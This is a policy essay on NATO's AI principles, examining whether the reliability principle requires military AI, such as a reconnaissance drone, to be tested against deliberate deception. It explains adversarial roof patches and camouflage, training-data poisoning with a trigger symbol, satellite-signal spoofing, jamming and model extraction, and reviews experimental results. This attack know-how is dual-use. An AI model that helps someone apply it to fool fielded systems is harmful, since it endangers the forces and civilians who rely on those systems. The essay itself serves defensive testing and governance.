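# Reliability and Governability in NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI

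## NATO's six principles and what it means to manipulate an AI system

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. On 21 October 2021, its members' defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first strategy for artificial intelligence (NATO, 2021). The strategy contains six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence. Two of them, reliability and governability, are relevant when an enemy deceives a military AI system. Reliability concerns how forces test the system beforehand, and governability concerns whether people can stop it when it goes wrong.

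### Where the principles came from

NATO's senior civilian and military bodies took up AI and other new technologies in 2018, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021). The worry was practical as much as moral. General Denis Mercier, then head of the command that leads NATO's military adaptation, warned that legal, ethical and political differences between members could "endanger our capacity to operate together". If two countries have different rules about what an AI system may do, their forces may be unable to use such systems together, even if their equipment connects well.

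NATO's drafters had precedents to draw on. In an article published by NATO (2020), the deputy head of its Innovation Unit pointed to public commitments that some member governments had already made and to 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons from a United Nations expert group. The United States had adopted five principles in February 2020, and Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that NATO's six are similar. By July 2021, NATO was promising that principles of responsible use would be "at the core" of its strategy, according to VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up*.

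The summary of the strategy that NATO published contains all six. In brief:

- Lawfulness: people develop and use AI applications in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- Responsibility and accountability: they do so with appropriate judgment and care, and some human being is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: the applications are understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, and open to review.
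- Reliability: each application has an explicit, well-defined use case (a stated task and conditions), and undergoes testing for safety, security and robustness within it throughout its life.
- Governability: people can interact with the application appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and take steps such as disengaging or deactivating it when it shows unintended behaviour.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

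### What kind of commitment they are

In the operative sentence, "Allies and NATO" (Allies are the member states) commit to ensuring that the AI applications they "develop and consider for deployment" will accord with the six principles. The commitment is political because it rests on a policy that defence ministers agreed, not on a treaty. The published summary contains no penalty for a member that falls short and no procedure for determining whether one has.

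The principles also "do not affect or supersede" members' existing national and international obligations and commitments. A state bound by the laws of war could not excuse breaking them by citing its compliance with a NATO principle. A state with national AI principles keeps those as well. NATO describes its six principles as a "baseline" and as the foundation for more detailed practices to come.

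The words "develop and consider for deployment" apply the commitment to systems before they are fielded. They cover systems that a force builds and, on a natural reading, those it is thinking of buying. Alone, they would leave some doubt about equipment already in service, but NATO adds that the principles apply "at the various stages" of an application's lifecycle and to all types of AI application. This makes it hard to argue from the text that the commitment ends at delivery.

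None of the six principles is specific enough to be a standard in NATO's usual sense, although NATO said in announcing the strategy in 2021 that it "sets standards of responsible use". A NATO standard is usually a detailed agreement on equipment or procedure, which a supplier can meet or fail to meet, whereas "appropriate" human-machine interaction could mean many things. Stanley-Lockman, writing shortly before the strategy appeared, called NATO a non-regulatory body and thought its more distinctive contribution could lie in standardisation, which would come after the principles and make them specific.

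### The NATO Enterprise and the Allies

The Allies and the NATO Enterprise both make the commitment, but they are in very different positions. The Allies are sovereign countries with armed forces. The NATO Enterprise is the organisation itself, including its civilian and military staffs, strategic commands and research facilities. The Business of Government (2025) puts the number of bodies in the Enterprise at 57, based on an interview with NATO's chief information officer.

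The Enterprise has little military equipment, and NATO has no forces of its own, according to its *Troop contributions* page. Members offer troops and equipment for each operation. National governments make the final decision and may restrict how commanders use what they send. NATO does own some specialised equipment, such as its AWACS radar aircraft and a ground surveillance system. According to an older NATO page, *Troops and Equipment*, it also planned to operate five large Global Hawk surveillance drones. These systems are exceptions, and most of the AI that NATO-led forces would use in a war does not belong to the Enterprise.

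The six principles cover, for example, a reconnaissance drone that navigates by satellite and carries a camera with vehicle-recognition software, whoever owns it. But a member's army would buy the drone under its own country's procurement rules, while a NATO body would buy it under the Enterprise's. In its July strategy for cooperation with industry, NATO (2026) treats the two as separate buyers, each with established procedures.

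The instruments meant to put the principles into effect also set stronger expectations for NATO Enterprise bodies than for Allies. NATO expects Enterprise bodies to comply with the certification standard once the review board that ministers created in 2022 issues it, while Allies may use the board's tools voluntarily. Similarly, Enterprise bodies "shall strive" to apply the Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO (2026) published in January, while member nations are "advised and strongly encouraged" to align with it where appropriate.

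That strategy's advice becomes mandatory only for a nation that joins the shared networks used for NATO-led operations. This requirement has little to do with AI safety. Its purpose is to make forces and digital systems work together from the outset, and the strategy's line on AI concerns NATO's own digital services, where NATO wants to speed up the use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles. An army that connects its drones to a NATO network takes on duties about connecting them, but the strategy does not require it to prove to NATO that the vehicle-recognition software resists deception.

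NATO's 2021 summary refers to using AI responsibly across "the enterprise, mission support and operational levels". These terms match a scheme from the RAND think tank that NATO's innovation official had recommended a year earlier, and "enterprise" here does not mean the NATO Enterprise. In that scheme, "enterprise AI" is office software, such as personnel or finance systems, where a failure endangers nobody. "Mission support AI" covers uses such as logistics and intelligence. "Operational AI" is used in missions, in much less controlled surroundings, and includes the control software of unmanned vehicles. The drone belongs to this last group, where the consequences of failure can be most serious.

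### From 2021 to 2026

NATO has kept the same six principles, under the same names, since 2021, and has added related documents. It reported that on 13 October 2022 defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and AI Review Board, whose first task would be a certification standard, and approved the alliance's first Autonomy Implementation Plan. In the plan's published summary, NATO states that all six principles apply to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", so a ministry buying the drone cannot easily argue that the principles are irrelevant because it is buying an aircraft.

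NATO revised its AI strategy on 10 July 2024, at the Washington summit. The main reason was the wide spread since 2021 of generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. The summary of the revised strategy lists the six principles by name and does not reword them. It calls for the NATO Enterprise to have a growing range of AI uses "adhering to" the principles. For the Allies' own capabilities, the aim is "measurable steps to integrate AI" through NATO's defence planning. That line does not mention the principles, but the summary says elsewhere that Allied test facilities must be able to judge whether an application accords with them. Breaking Defense, in *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), reported that NATO had not yet released the full strategy and that the summary included few details.

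NATO had 30 members when ministers agreed on the principles. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so the Washington summit that year was the first at which the leaders of all 32 current members endorsed an AI strategy containing the principles.

The six principles still stand. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists them all, credits them to the 2021 strategy, and presents that strategy and its 2024 revision as working together. It describes the review board as the focal point for responsible AI, but gives far more space to adopting technology quickly. Under a plan that leaders endorsed in June 2025, members aim to get new technology into their armed forces within 24 months at most. The Digital Strategy's wording is consistent with this emphasis on speed, since "with consideration for" is weaker than the 2021 phrase "in accordance with". But the Digital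 Strategy does not amend the 2021 commitment, so the stronger wording that members agreed to still applies.

### How the drone turns signals into decisions

To see where an opponent can interfere, it helps to follow what happens inside the drone when nobody does.

The software receives the camera's picture as a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour at each point. A learned model multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to another layer that does the same, and so on through many layers. The early layers typically pick out edges and patches of contrast, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. The model then gives each of its categories a score, perhaps 0.91 for "truck", 0.06 for "tank" and 0.03 for "car", and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

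Developers set the model's weights by training it. They collect a large set of correctly labeled pictures, run them through the model, measure how far its scores are from the right answers, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the errors are few. The method depends heavily on its data. NATO's innovation official observed in 2020 that machine learning performs poorly with small or inaccurate data sets. The trained weights record the statistical patterns that went with the label "truck" in those particular pictures. A score of 0.91 means that the new picture fits those patterns well. It does not guarantee that there is a truck in the field, and the simplest designs assign one of the labels they were trained on even to a kind of object that was not in the training pictures.

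A label has no effect until other software acts on it. For example, the drone might have a rule that whenever "tank" scores above 0.8, it marks the location on the operator's map and starts circling. The location comes from a separate process. A receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four navigation satellites and calculates its position from the differences in arrival time. The autopilot compares that position with the planned route and steers accordingly. The operator sees the two results combined, as a tank at a given set of coordinates.

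NATO's usage suggests that its AI principles cover an attack on the receiver, even though the receiver does ordinary arithmetic and only the first chain involves learning. The 2020 article counted "the smart software behind autonomous physical systems" as AI, and the Autonomy Implementation Plan refers to AI-enabled systems as wholes. On that reading, the "application" is the drone and everything it depends on to do its task. This reading is also more useful to a commander, because a report with the correct label but the wrong location is still wrong.

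### How an opponent can interfere

Adversarial manipulation is any deliberate act by an opponent that makes an AI system err. Its several forms differ in what the opponent needs access to.

The least demanding way to manipulate the system is to change what the camera sees, which an opponent can do without touching the drone. Armies have long used paint, netting and dummy vehicles against human observers. Opponents of a learned model can also exploit the fact that it relies on different patterns than people do. A suitably designed marking on a tank's roof can lower the model's score for "tank" and raise its score for another label, while a person looking at the same picture sees a tank with an odd marking. Such deceptive inputs tend to be less dependable outdoors than in a laboratory, since distance, angle and light all change the picture. But when one works, the drone's operator has no obvious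 sign of it, because the wrong label looks like any other and may have a high score.

An opponent can corrupt the training data long before the flight. For example, if the developers gather some of their pictures from public collections or a supplier, an opponent might slip in images of military trucks that bear a certain symbol and are labelled "car". The model learns to classify trucks with that symbol as cars. It still performs well on ordinary test pictures, which do not contain the symbol, so more testing of the same sort would not find the fault. The model then fails when the opponent paints the symbol on real trucks.

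Spoofing attacks a system's sensors by feeding them false signals that resemble real ones. Satellite navigation signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. The receiver then calculates a wrong position, perhaps by kilometres, and the autopilot uses that position to steer the drone, which takes it off its real route. The drone's vehicle recognition may still be flawless. Every component works as designed, and the operator's screen shows the drone on its planned route.

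Jamming is a cruder method, in which the opponent drowns out the signal with noise. If the target is satellite navigation, the drone loses track of its position. If it is the radio link, the operator loses the picture and the ability to send commands, including a command to stop. What the drone does next depends on its design. It might circle, turn for home or carry on with the task. Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing because the signal disappears, but it is less easy to tell from an ordinary fault or from a hill between the drone and its operator.

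Intrusion into software requires the most access and lets an opponent do the most. An opponent who gets into the ground station, or into the system that delivers updates, can replace the model's weights, raise the threshold at which the drone reports a tank, or alter what the operator sees. They could also disable the function that switches the drone off. Other software is open to the same kinds of attack, and much of the defence is ordinary computer security. But tampering is harder to spot in a learned model, because no engineer can check its millions of weights by reading them.

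A threat model is a statement of what an opponent is assumed to know, have access to and be able to do. Any claim that the drone is robust depends on one. Flying the drone over tanks with strange markings provides evidence of its robustness against an opponent who can paint tanks, but not against one who has a transmitter or a password to the update server.

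## What NATO's strategies say about deliberate interference

NATO's definition of reliability does not mention enemies. NATO addressed them in a separate part of the 2021 strategy and again in documents from 2022 and 2024. Only summaries of these three documents are public, so a passage missing from a summary may still be in the full text.

### The interference paragraphs of 2021

The 2021 summary has a short section headed "Minimising Interference in Allied AI". It predicts that some states and other actors will try to exploit "defects or limitations" in the alliance's AI. NATO and the Allies therefore "must strive" to protect their use of AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", in line with the reliability principle, and can use AI-enabled cyber defence to help.

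"Must strive" creates a duty to make an effort. A defence ministry does not breach that duty just because an enemy fools one of its drones, since no system can withstand every attempt to deceive it. But a ministry would struggle to show that it had made the effort if it bought the drone without asking how an enemy might fool it.

The phrase "defects or limitations" covers more than faulty software. If an opponent puts a marking on a tank's roof that makes the drone report a truck, the opponent has exploited a limitation of learned models, even though the vehicle-recognition model may contain no mistake that an engineer could fix. It is less clear whether a satellite receiver that accepts false signals has a limitation "within our AI technologies", as the sentence requires. It does if the AI application includes everything the drone depends on, but a supplier could argue for a narrower reading.

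The reference to reliability matters most. Without it, a manufacturer could claim that a robust drone only has to cope with rain, dust and a scratched lens. Because NATO placed manipulation under the reliability principle, tests for security and robustness have to take some account of people who want the drone to fail. Neither of the later summaries links manipulation to any of the six principles. NATO also did not link manipulation to governability in 2021, although an operator who switches off a deceived drone also limits the damage. The interference paragraphs cover how to keep an opponent from succeeding, but not what a commander should do after an opponent has succeeded.

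NATO also said that it and the Allies "should" draw up suitable requirements for certifying the security of AI. Its examples were frameworks for analysing particular threats and security audits designed for "stress-testing". A threat analysis framework is a method for producing a threat model, and an audit can then try the attacks that the analysis identified. For the drone, the analysis might list a tank crew with paint, a unit with a radio transmitter and an employee at the company that supplied the training pictures. The auditors would attempt what each attacker could do and record how the drone responded.

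NATO put "stress-testing" in quotation marks but did not define it, and the published text does not specify who would carry out the audits, how demanding they should be or what would count as a pass. "Should" is also weaker than the "must" of the previous paragraph. Even so, this is the most specific passage in NATO's published AI strategies on testing against an opponent, because it starts with the threat and derives the test from it.

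Even in 2021, only two of the part's four paragraphs dealt with protecting the AI itself. A third covered critical infrastructure and civil preparedness, where AI may create weaknesses that opponents could use. The other covered disinformation intended to make the public distrust the military use of AI.

### Deception in the Autonomy Implementation Plan

A year later, NATO wrote in the summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan that the alliance has to protect against "interference and deception in our systems" to keep its technological edge. The word "deception" does not occur in the 2021 text.

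"Deception" better describes much of what could happen to the drone. An enemy who broadcasts a false satellite position deceives a receiver that is working as its makers intended, without sabotaging anything. The plan also covers more than AI, since "our systems", in a plan about autonomous systems, plainly includes the aircraft with its receiver and autopilot. The receiver is therefore covered whether or not it counts as AI.

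The same sentence also covers the dangers that opponents will use autonomous systems against the alliance's forces and populations, and that they will acquire its technology. NATO thus distinguished an attack on an Allied system from an attack with an enemy system. Spoofing an Allied drone is interference, while sending an enemy drone is harmful use and calls for a quite different defence. The distinction is less clear in the 2024 text.

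The plan has less detail than the 2021 strategy on what to do about deception. Its summary contains no certification requirement, threat analysis or audit. It lists "necessary security measures" against "novel threats related to autonomous systems" among the desired outcomes, but NATO specified neither the measures nor the threats. NATO also wants Allied forces to hold regular exercises and experiments with autonomous systems. Exercises would be a good opportunity to test how a drone responds to jamming, though their stated purpose is to get such systems deployed at scale.

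### What the 2024 revision dropped and added

The summary of the revised 2024 strategy has a part headed "Minimising adversarial interference and protecting against the adversarial use of AI". The 2021 heading referred to interference "in Allied AI", but NATO left those words out in 2024, and they do not appear in the three paragraphs under the new heading.

The first of these paragraphs describes safety concerns about emerging AI as significant, especially in military use, and commits NATO to influencing international norms and standards. The next paragraph covers disinformation, gender-based violence that technology makes easier, and information operations that use AI, which NATO warned could affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise its armed forces. The last paragraph calls for strategic foresight, such as planning for alternative scenarios. The only interference NATO described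 is with elections, societies and morale, so a reader who had not seen the 2021 text could reasonably conclude that the heading referred to this kind of interference.

The vocabulary of the three summaries shows how much changed:

| Term | 2021 AI strategy | 2022 autonomy plan | 2024 revised AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes | Yes | In the heading only |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
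| Sabotage | Yes | No | No |
| Deception | No | Yes | No |
| Robustness | Yes | No | No |
| Threat analysis | Yes | No | No |
| Stress-testing | Yes | No | No |
| Certification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NATO came close to discussing deliberate interference in a few passages of the 2024 summary. It named reliability among the six principles, and the 2021 definition of reliability includes robustness, so the summary includes robustness by reference. NATO also wrote that AI systems require "trusted, quality data". That could cover training images doctored by an opponent, but the only flaw NATO specified was unintended bias. It also hoped that cooperation with industry would reduce the risk of adversaries exploiting Allied technology. That sentence also deals with intellectual property and access to vital components, so it is more likely about theft and supply than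 about fooling a drone in flight.

The revised strategy goes further than the 2021 version on testing in general. One of its desired outcomes is "key elements" of an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. These elements "will utilize" test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. In 2021, NATO wrote only that national test centres "could support" its ambitions. Breaking Defense pointed out this change of verb and judged the new text on testing much more detailed and directive.

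Most of the detail is about capacity for testing and certification. NATO wants to know what testing services, skilled testers, safety bodies and certification functions exist, and how mature they are. It also wants access, for itself and the Allies, to laboratories and "sandboxes", which are enclosed settings where a system can fail harmlessly. It would use this to develop a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in TEVV and certification. This would be a modest product, though useful to a ministry with little experience of testing AI.

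The most important addition for the drone is that Allied test facilities "need to be able to determine" whether people can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles. NATO says they can test under "a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions". An enemy transmitter near the flight path is surely an operational condition, so a facility judging the drone against the reliability principle would have good grounds to include one.

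However, a facility could also satisfy the wording without testing against an opponent, by flying the drone at dusk, in fog and with a tired operator. Testers who vary the conditions usually choose ones the drone is likely to meet, whereas an opponent searches for the one that makes it fail. The 2021 text addressed this by putting threat analysis first. The 2024 text gives more detail on where testing will happen and less on whom it should guard against. In 2021 NATO also asked for *security* certification, whereas in 2024 it wrote of certifying AI technologies in general, with test facilities to judge whether applications can be used "safely". Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attack, so the choice of word could affect what a facility tests, although nothing indicates that NATO's drafters intended the distinction.

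### Why the detail may have disappeared

NATO has not explained the change. One possibility is that the 2021 paragraphs still apply and the drafters saw no need to repeat them. The public record supports well the claim that the paragraphs still apply. NATO (2024) described the revision as building on the 2021 strategy, and the summary does not withdraw the earlier paragraphs. NATO kept the aim to "protect and monitor our AI technologies" and added a phrase about managing related risks. On its innovation page, updated in November 2026, NATO still treats the two strategies as jointly setting out its aims. The Allies therefore probably must still strive to prevent manipulation.

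It is harder to believe that NATO thought the interference paragraphs needed no repeating. NATO repeats itself freely elsewhere. The 2024 summary restates the four aims of 2021 almost word for word, and the 2022 plan reuses the 2021 paragraph on disinformation, with "autonomous systems" in place of AI. It would also be odd for NATO to keep a heading for the interference paragraphs if it thought that.

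NATO has also changed how it describes its aims. The November 2026 page still lists four, but support for developing "innovative AI capabilities" has replaced protection of the alliance's AI technologies. The remaining aim about protection concerns threats from adversaries' use of AI. The page does mention "interference and manipulation" in connection with *Foster and Protect*, the overarching technology strategy that defence ministers endorsed in February 2021. But the phrase there concerns protecting emerging technologies and the "innovation ecosystems" around them, which suggests hostile investment and espionage at least as much as the spoofing of a receiver.

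Another explanation is that NATO's attention moved to generative AI and disinformation. Officials' statements before the summit support this explanation. In November 2023 David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told reporters that the new version would include language on generative AI, according to C4ISRNET. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, described the coming revision as having "a focus on accelerating responsible adoption". The main challenges of AI for defence listed in the slides include poor data, opaque models, a more complicated cyber threat and "adversarial use", but not manipulation of NATO's own AI, unless that falls under the cyber threat.

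NATO's July 2024 announcement was similar. It presented AI-enabled disinformation as an issue that the strategy identified "for the first time". The 2021 paragraph on disinformation does not contradict this, because it concerned false stories about military AI rather than false stories made with AI. The announcement's answer to adversarial use was "increased strategic foresight and analysis", and it did not mention protecting Allied systems from deception.

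But people working with NATO continued to study manipulation. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a study of how adversaries might counter military AI, conducted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in partnership with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist. The researchers reviewed open sources, interviewed experts and held a closed workshop. Their catalogue of possible attacks includes poisoned training data, stolen model weights and spoofed sensors. The experts considered four actions most likely: blinding the sensors of reconnaissance systems, feeding algorithms misinformation that fits no pattern they have learned, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They judged people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing hardware.

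This was a foresight study, and Kunertova noted that the AI strategy encourages such work. The 2024 paragraph on foresight therefore has some bearing on interference, since this kind of research can help inform a threat analysis. It cannot replace a threat analysis for a particular drone. The study uses expert opinion to rank likely attacks and did not test them on any system.

Kunertova also argued that AI does not make military systems vulnerable in fundamentally new ways compared with existing cyber risks. If so, NATO might have felt able to leave the matter to its cyber defence policies. Those policies work well enough against an intruder who alters the drone's software, but they work badly against a painted tank, because the opponent never touches a network and a cyber defence team would have nothing to detect.

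The remaining explanation is that the detail exists but is secret. Van Weel had said of the revision, "We will make it as public as we can", which implies that some of it would stay secret. He had been franker when he presented the first strategy in December 2021, saying "We try to keep secrets a lot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

NATO's summaries omit material from the full strategies. According to the 2024 summary, the 2021 strategy had "four Aims and six Outcomes". The 2021 summary lists the four aims but not the outcomes, so the public version leaves out at least one part of that strategy. A similar cut in 2024 would explain the heading on adversarial interference, because someone shortening the document could have removed the paragraphs on protecting Allied AI and left their heading. NATO would also have had a motive for the cut, since a detailed account of how forces test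 for weaknesses could help an enemy find them. Kunertova recommended that NATO keep its sensitive AI assets opaque to adversaries.

Secrecy does not fully explain why NATO did not reprint the 2021 paragraphs, since they gave away nothing useful to an enemy. Officials' remarks establish that NATO withholds text, but not that the withheld text deals with spoofing or poisoned data.

The evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations, that the 2021 commitment remains in force and that by 2024 NATO was more interested in other things. The full revised strategy may well contain more on interference, and the member governments that agreed to it could check. A company bidding to supply the drone cannot rely on that. Of NATO's published AI strategies, it has to consult the 2021 one to find out whether its product should resist manipulation.

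*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, argues that the United States has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy because of its competition with China. European members had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. The brief's evidence includes a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI. The memorandum also calls for protecting models from Chinese influence, so the US government is evidently still concerned about some forms of interference. The brief does not claim that American forces have stopped testing their drones against spoofing. But a European army that buys an American drone would be wise to put the threat analysis and the audit in the contract, since it can no longer assume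 that the US government would insist on them.

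## What the reliability principle requires

Under NATO's reliability principle, AI applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases". Their safety, security and robustness will undergo "testing and assurance" within those use cases and throughout the "entire life cycle", including through NATO or national certification. An army that wants its supplier to test a drone against deception can cite this principle in the contract.

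When NATO published its AI strategy, Kaushik (2021) objected in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that terms such as "appropriate levels" needed explaining. Three of the six principles contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", but the reliability principle does not, so a supplier has less room to argue that this duty depends on the circumstances.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

A use case is explicit if somebody has written it down, and well-defined if a reader can tell whether a particular flight falls inside it. "Find military vehicles" is explicit but too vague to be well-defined. "Report tracked vehicles on open farmland, in daylight, from 300 to 1,000 metres up, to an operator who checks each report" is much better. From it, a tester knows what to photograph, and a commander knows that a night flight over a town is outside the use case. NATO did not specify who writes or approves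 the use case, although whoever sets the boundary also decides what the testers must test.

Robustness overlaps with safety and security. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define it as stable performance across varied and unexpected conditions, and distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. For the drone, a safety test might check that it lands harmlessly when the battery fails, and a security test might check that an outsider cannot take over its radio link. A robustness test would check that it still recognises a tank in haze (non-adversarial) or a tank whose crew has painted it to confuse the software (adversarial).

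NATO promised testing and assurance of the robustness of AI applications, but did not guarantee that they will be robust. A requirement for testing alone would be met even if a drone failed every test. Assurance requires more, because engineers use the word to mean justified confidence in a system, and a failed test does not justify confidence. However, NATO set no pass mark. An army might accept a 2% error rate in a drone that counts lorries for a supply plan and reject it in one that reports targets to the artillery.

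The phrase "entire life cycle" matters more for a learned model than for most equipment. Each update to the model's weights can change its behaviour, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The drone can also become less robust even if its software hasn't changed, for example if an enemy designs an effective marking a year after the army accepted it. NATO did not say how often to retest. Failures in the field may not clearly show when to retest because, as Kunertova observed, the complexity of AI-enabled systems makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from malfunction.

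The principle calls for "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so a national procedure can suffice without a NATO one. But in 2021, the board that was to write NATO's AI standard did not yet exist. The established procedures for a drone were those for ordinary aircraft, such as airworthiness approval, which show whether it flies safely but very little about whether it can distinguish a tank from a truck. Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, but that sentence does not mention the Allies.

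### Robustness to chance and robustness to an opponent

Alhajjar (2022) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay on the threat to NATO missions, that machine learning techniques "were not designed to compete with intelligent opponents". The essay gives separate formulas for a model's error on typical inputs and its error when an opponent searches for failures.

The average error is:

E[L(f(x), y)]

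Here x is a picture, y is the correct label, and f(x) is the label the detector gives. L is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. E is the average over all the pictures the use case would produce. The whole expression is how often the detector is wrong when nobody is trying to fool it.

The worst-case error is:

E[max over d in D of L(f(x + d), y)]

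D is the set of changes the opponent can make, and d is one of them. For each picture, the opponent picks the most damaging change, and the formula averages the results. The use case determines which pictures go into both averages. Only the worst-case formula contains D, and NATO does not specify D in its definition of reliability.

Suppose a detector errs on 2% of ordinary views of a tank, and the tank's crew can choose among 50 ways of presenting it, with different nets, angles and parking places. If the errors are independent, the detector gets all 50 right with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one presentation fools it is therefore about 64%, which is its worst-case error, even though its average error is only 2%.

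This calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The 50 results are independent. If the detector fails only in low sun, 50 different nets at noon gain the crew nothing.
- Each presentation has the ordinary 2% chance of success. A pattern that someone designed to fool the detector should do better.
- The crew knows which presentation works. If it has to guess, its chance stays at 2% however many options it has.

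Better average performance is of limited help because the chance of at least one error grows with use. If the maker cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the crew's chance of at least one error in 50 presentations falls from 64% to about 10%, but over 500 presentations it rises to 63%.

An opponent will work hardest to satisfy the assumption about knowledge. One way is to copy the model, typically by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) warns that a working replica of a military AI component would let an opponent develop and check evasion methods offline. It also shows that defences built to stop a single client fail when several clients coordinate. A reconnaissance drone does not answer the enemy's queries, but an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its model without them.

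The worst-case formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it lets the opponent choose a new change for every picture. A crew that paints its tank has to use the same pattern from every angle and at every hour. The error from the most damaging single pattern is max over d in D of E[L(f(x + d), y)], which can never exceed the worst-case error above. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that view cars from above, limits the attacker to one patch printed in advance.

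### Recent experiments on deceiving detectors

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare chance with deliberate attack. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on overhead pictures of cars. In test images, they added patterns to the cars' roofs, using software to adjust each pattern to lower the detector's score. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Mean average precision, the measure below, rises as the detector finds more vehicles and falls with false alarms.

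| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56.2% |
| With simulated weather and light changes | 34.2% |
| With a random pattern on the roof | 20.0% |
| With an optimised pattern on the roof | 6.0% |

Simulated weather lowered the detector's score by 22 points and the optimised pattern lowered it by 50, so a maker who tested only in bad weather would have seen less than half of the drop that the pattern could cause. A random pattern did much of the damage, presumably because it covered a large part of the car. Optimising the pattern lowered the score by another 14 points.

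The gap between random and optimised patterns was wider for people in camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, used software that divides cloth into angular coloured cells, much like a military splinter pattern, and moves the cells without changing the colours. The detector's average precision was 0.70 on computer-generated people dressed in a random arrangement of night colours, and 0.26 with the optimised arrangement of the same colours.

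The result depended heavily on what the attacker controlled. When the researchers placed a patch on each person instead of replacing the clothes, optimisation lowered precision by at most 0.06. The two trials used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why a robustness claim without a stated D means little. The camouflage also worked against detectors other than the one it was optimised for, with an average drop of 0.37. However, changing the colours of the same cells largely removed the effect. Mud or fading might do so too, but the researchers left tests on real cloth for later.

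Woo and Lee report physical results for patterns about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, filmed from a building about 40 metres up and a drone at about 60 metres. In the street scene, the roof patterns cut the detector's score for the cars to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Patterns on the ground around the car cut it only to 43% and 75%, although these had reduced the detector's confidence most in computer tests. This is probably because a roof pattern moves with the car, while a ground pattern easily falls out of line with it. Woo and Lee credit the table of these measurements to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the figures appear to come from an older trial. They still show that computer tests alone are a poor guide, because those tests ranked the attacks in the wrong order.

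Wang and colleagues provide newer physical evidence and also tested a defence. They trained a detector on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars, so that it would rely less on details an attacker can change. Against patched cars, their method raised the detector's confidence by up to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best existing defences. Confidence stayed above 0.90 on cars without patches. Trials with printed patches confirmed that the gain also holds in the physical world. The improvement is large, but it does not guarantee that the detector finds every patched car. This fits the January 2024 warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that there was no foolproof way to protect AI from misdirection.

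Much of the other physical evidence comes from scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model vehicle and reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long and a projector.

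Distance also limits adversarial patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches worked best 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, based on 20 trials at each distance and angle. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explains that changes in a patch's apparent size weaken its effect, and that many earlier studies tested patches mainly on computers. *VFACamou* (2026) tries to address the problem with clothing patterns meant to keep working as a reconnaissance drone changes its height and angle, and reports that they significantly reduce detection by several detectors.

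Together, these experiments are strong evidence that an opponent who searches for failures can do far more damage than chance. They are much weaker evidence of how often a military drone would miss a real tank, because the detectors were mostly standard civilian models, the full-size trials used cars at 40 to 60 metres, and a military system may also have a thermal camera or compare successive frames. An army can find out how its own drone performs only by testing it.

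### Can an opponent push the drone outside the principle?

NATO limited testing to the use case, but an opponent tries to put a drone in conditions that nobody tested. If the drone then fails, its supplier could say that it had left its use case and that the reliability principle no longer applied.

There are good reasons to require reliability only within stated conditions. A test supports claims only about the kinds of conditions it sampled, and without a boundary no test programme would ever end. The boundary also protects the user, since a commander who knows that nobody has tested a drone over snow can keep it on the ground in winter. Aircraft makers likewise guarantee a wing only up to a stated speed, and a wing that breaks at twice that speed isn't considered unreliable.

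But unlike a pilot, who chooses how fast to fly, the drone's operator has no control over whether the enemy paints its tanks. NATO's wording also counts against the supplier. Security is one of the three properties that need testing within the use case, and if the use case contains no attacker, there is nothing to test security against. The same strategy also links protection from manipulation to reliability. And the task is to find vehicles whose crews want to stay hidden, so attempts at concealment are a normal part of it.

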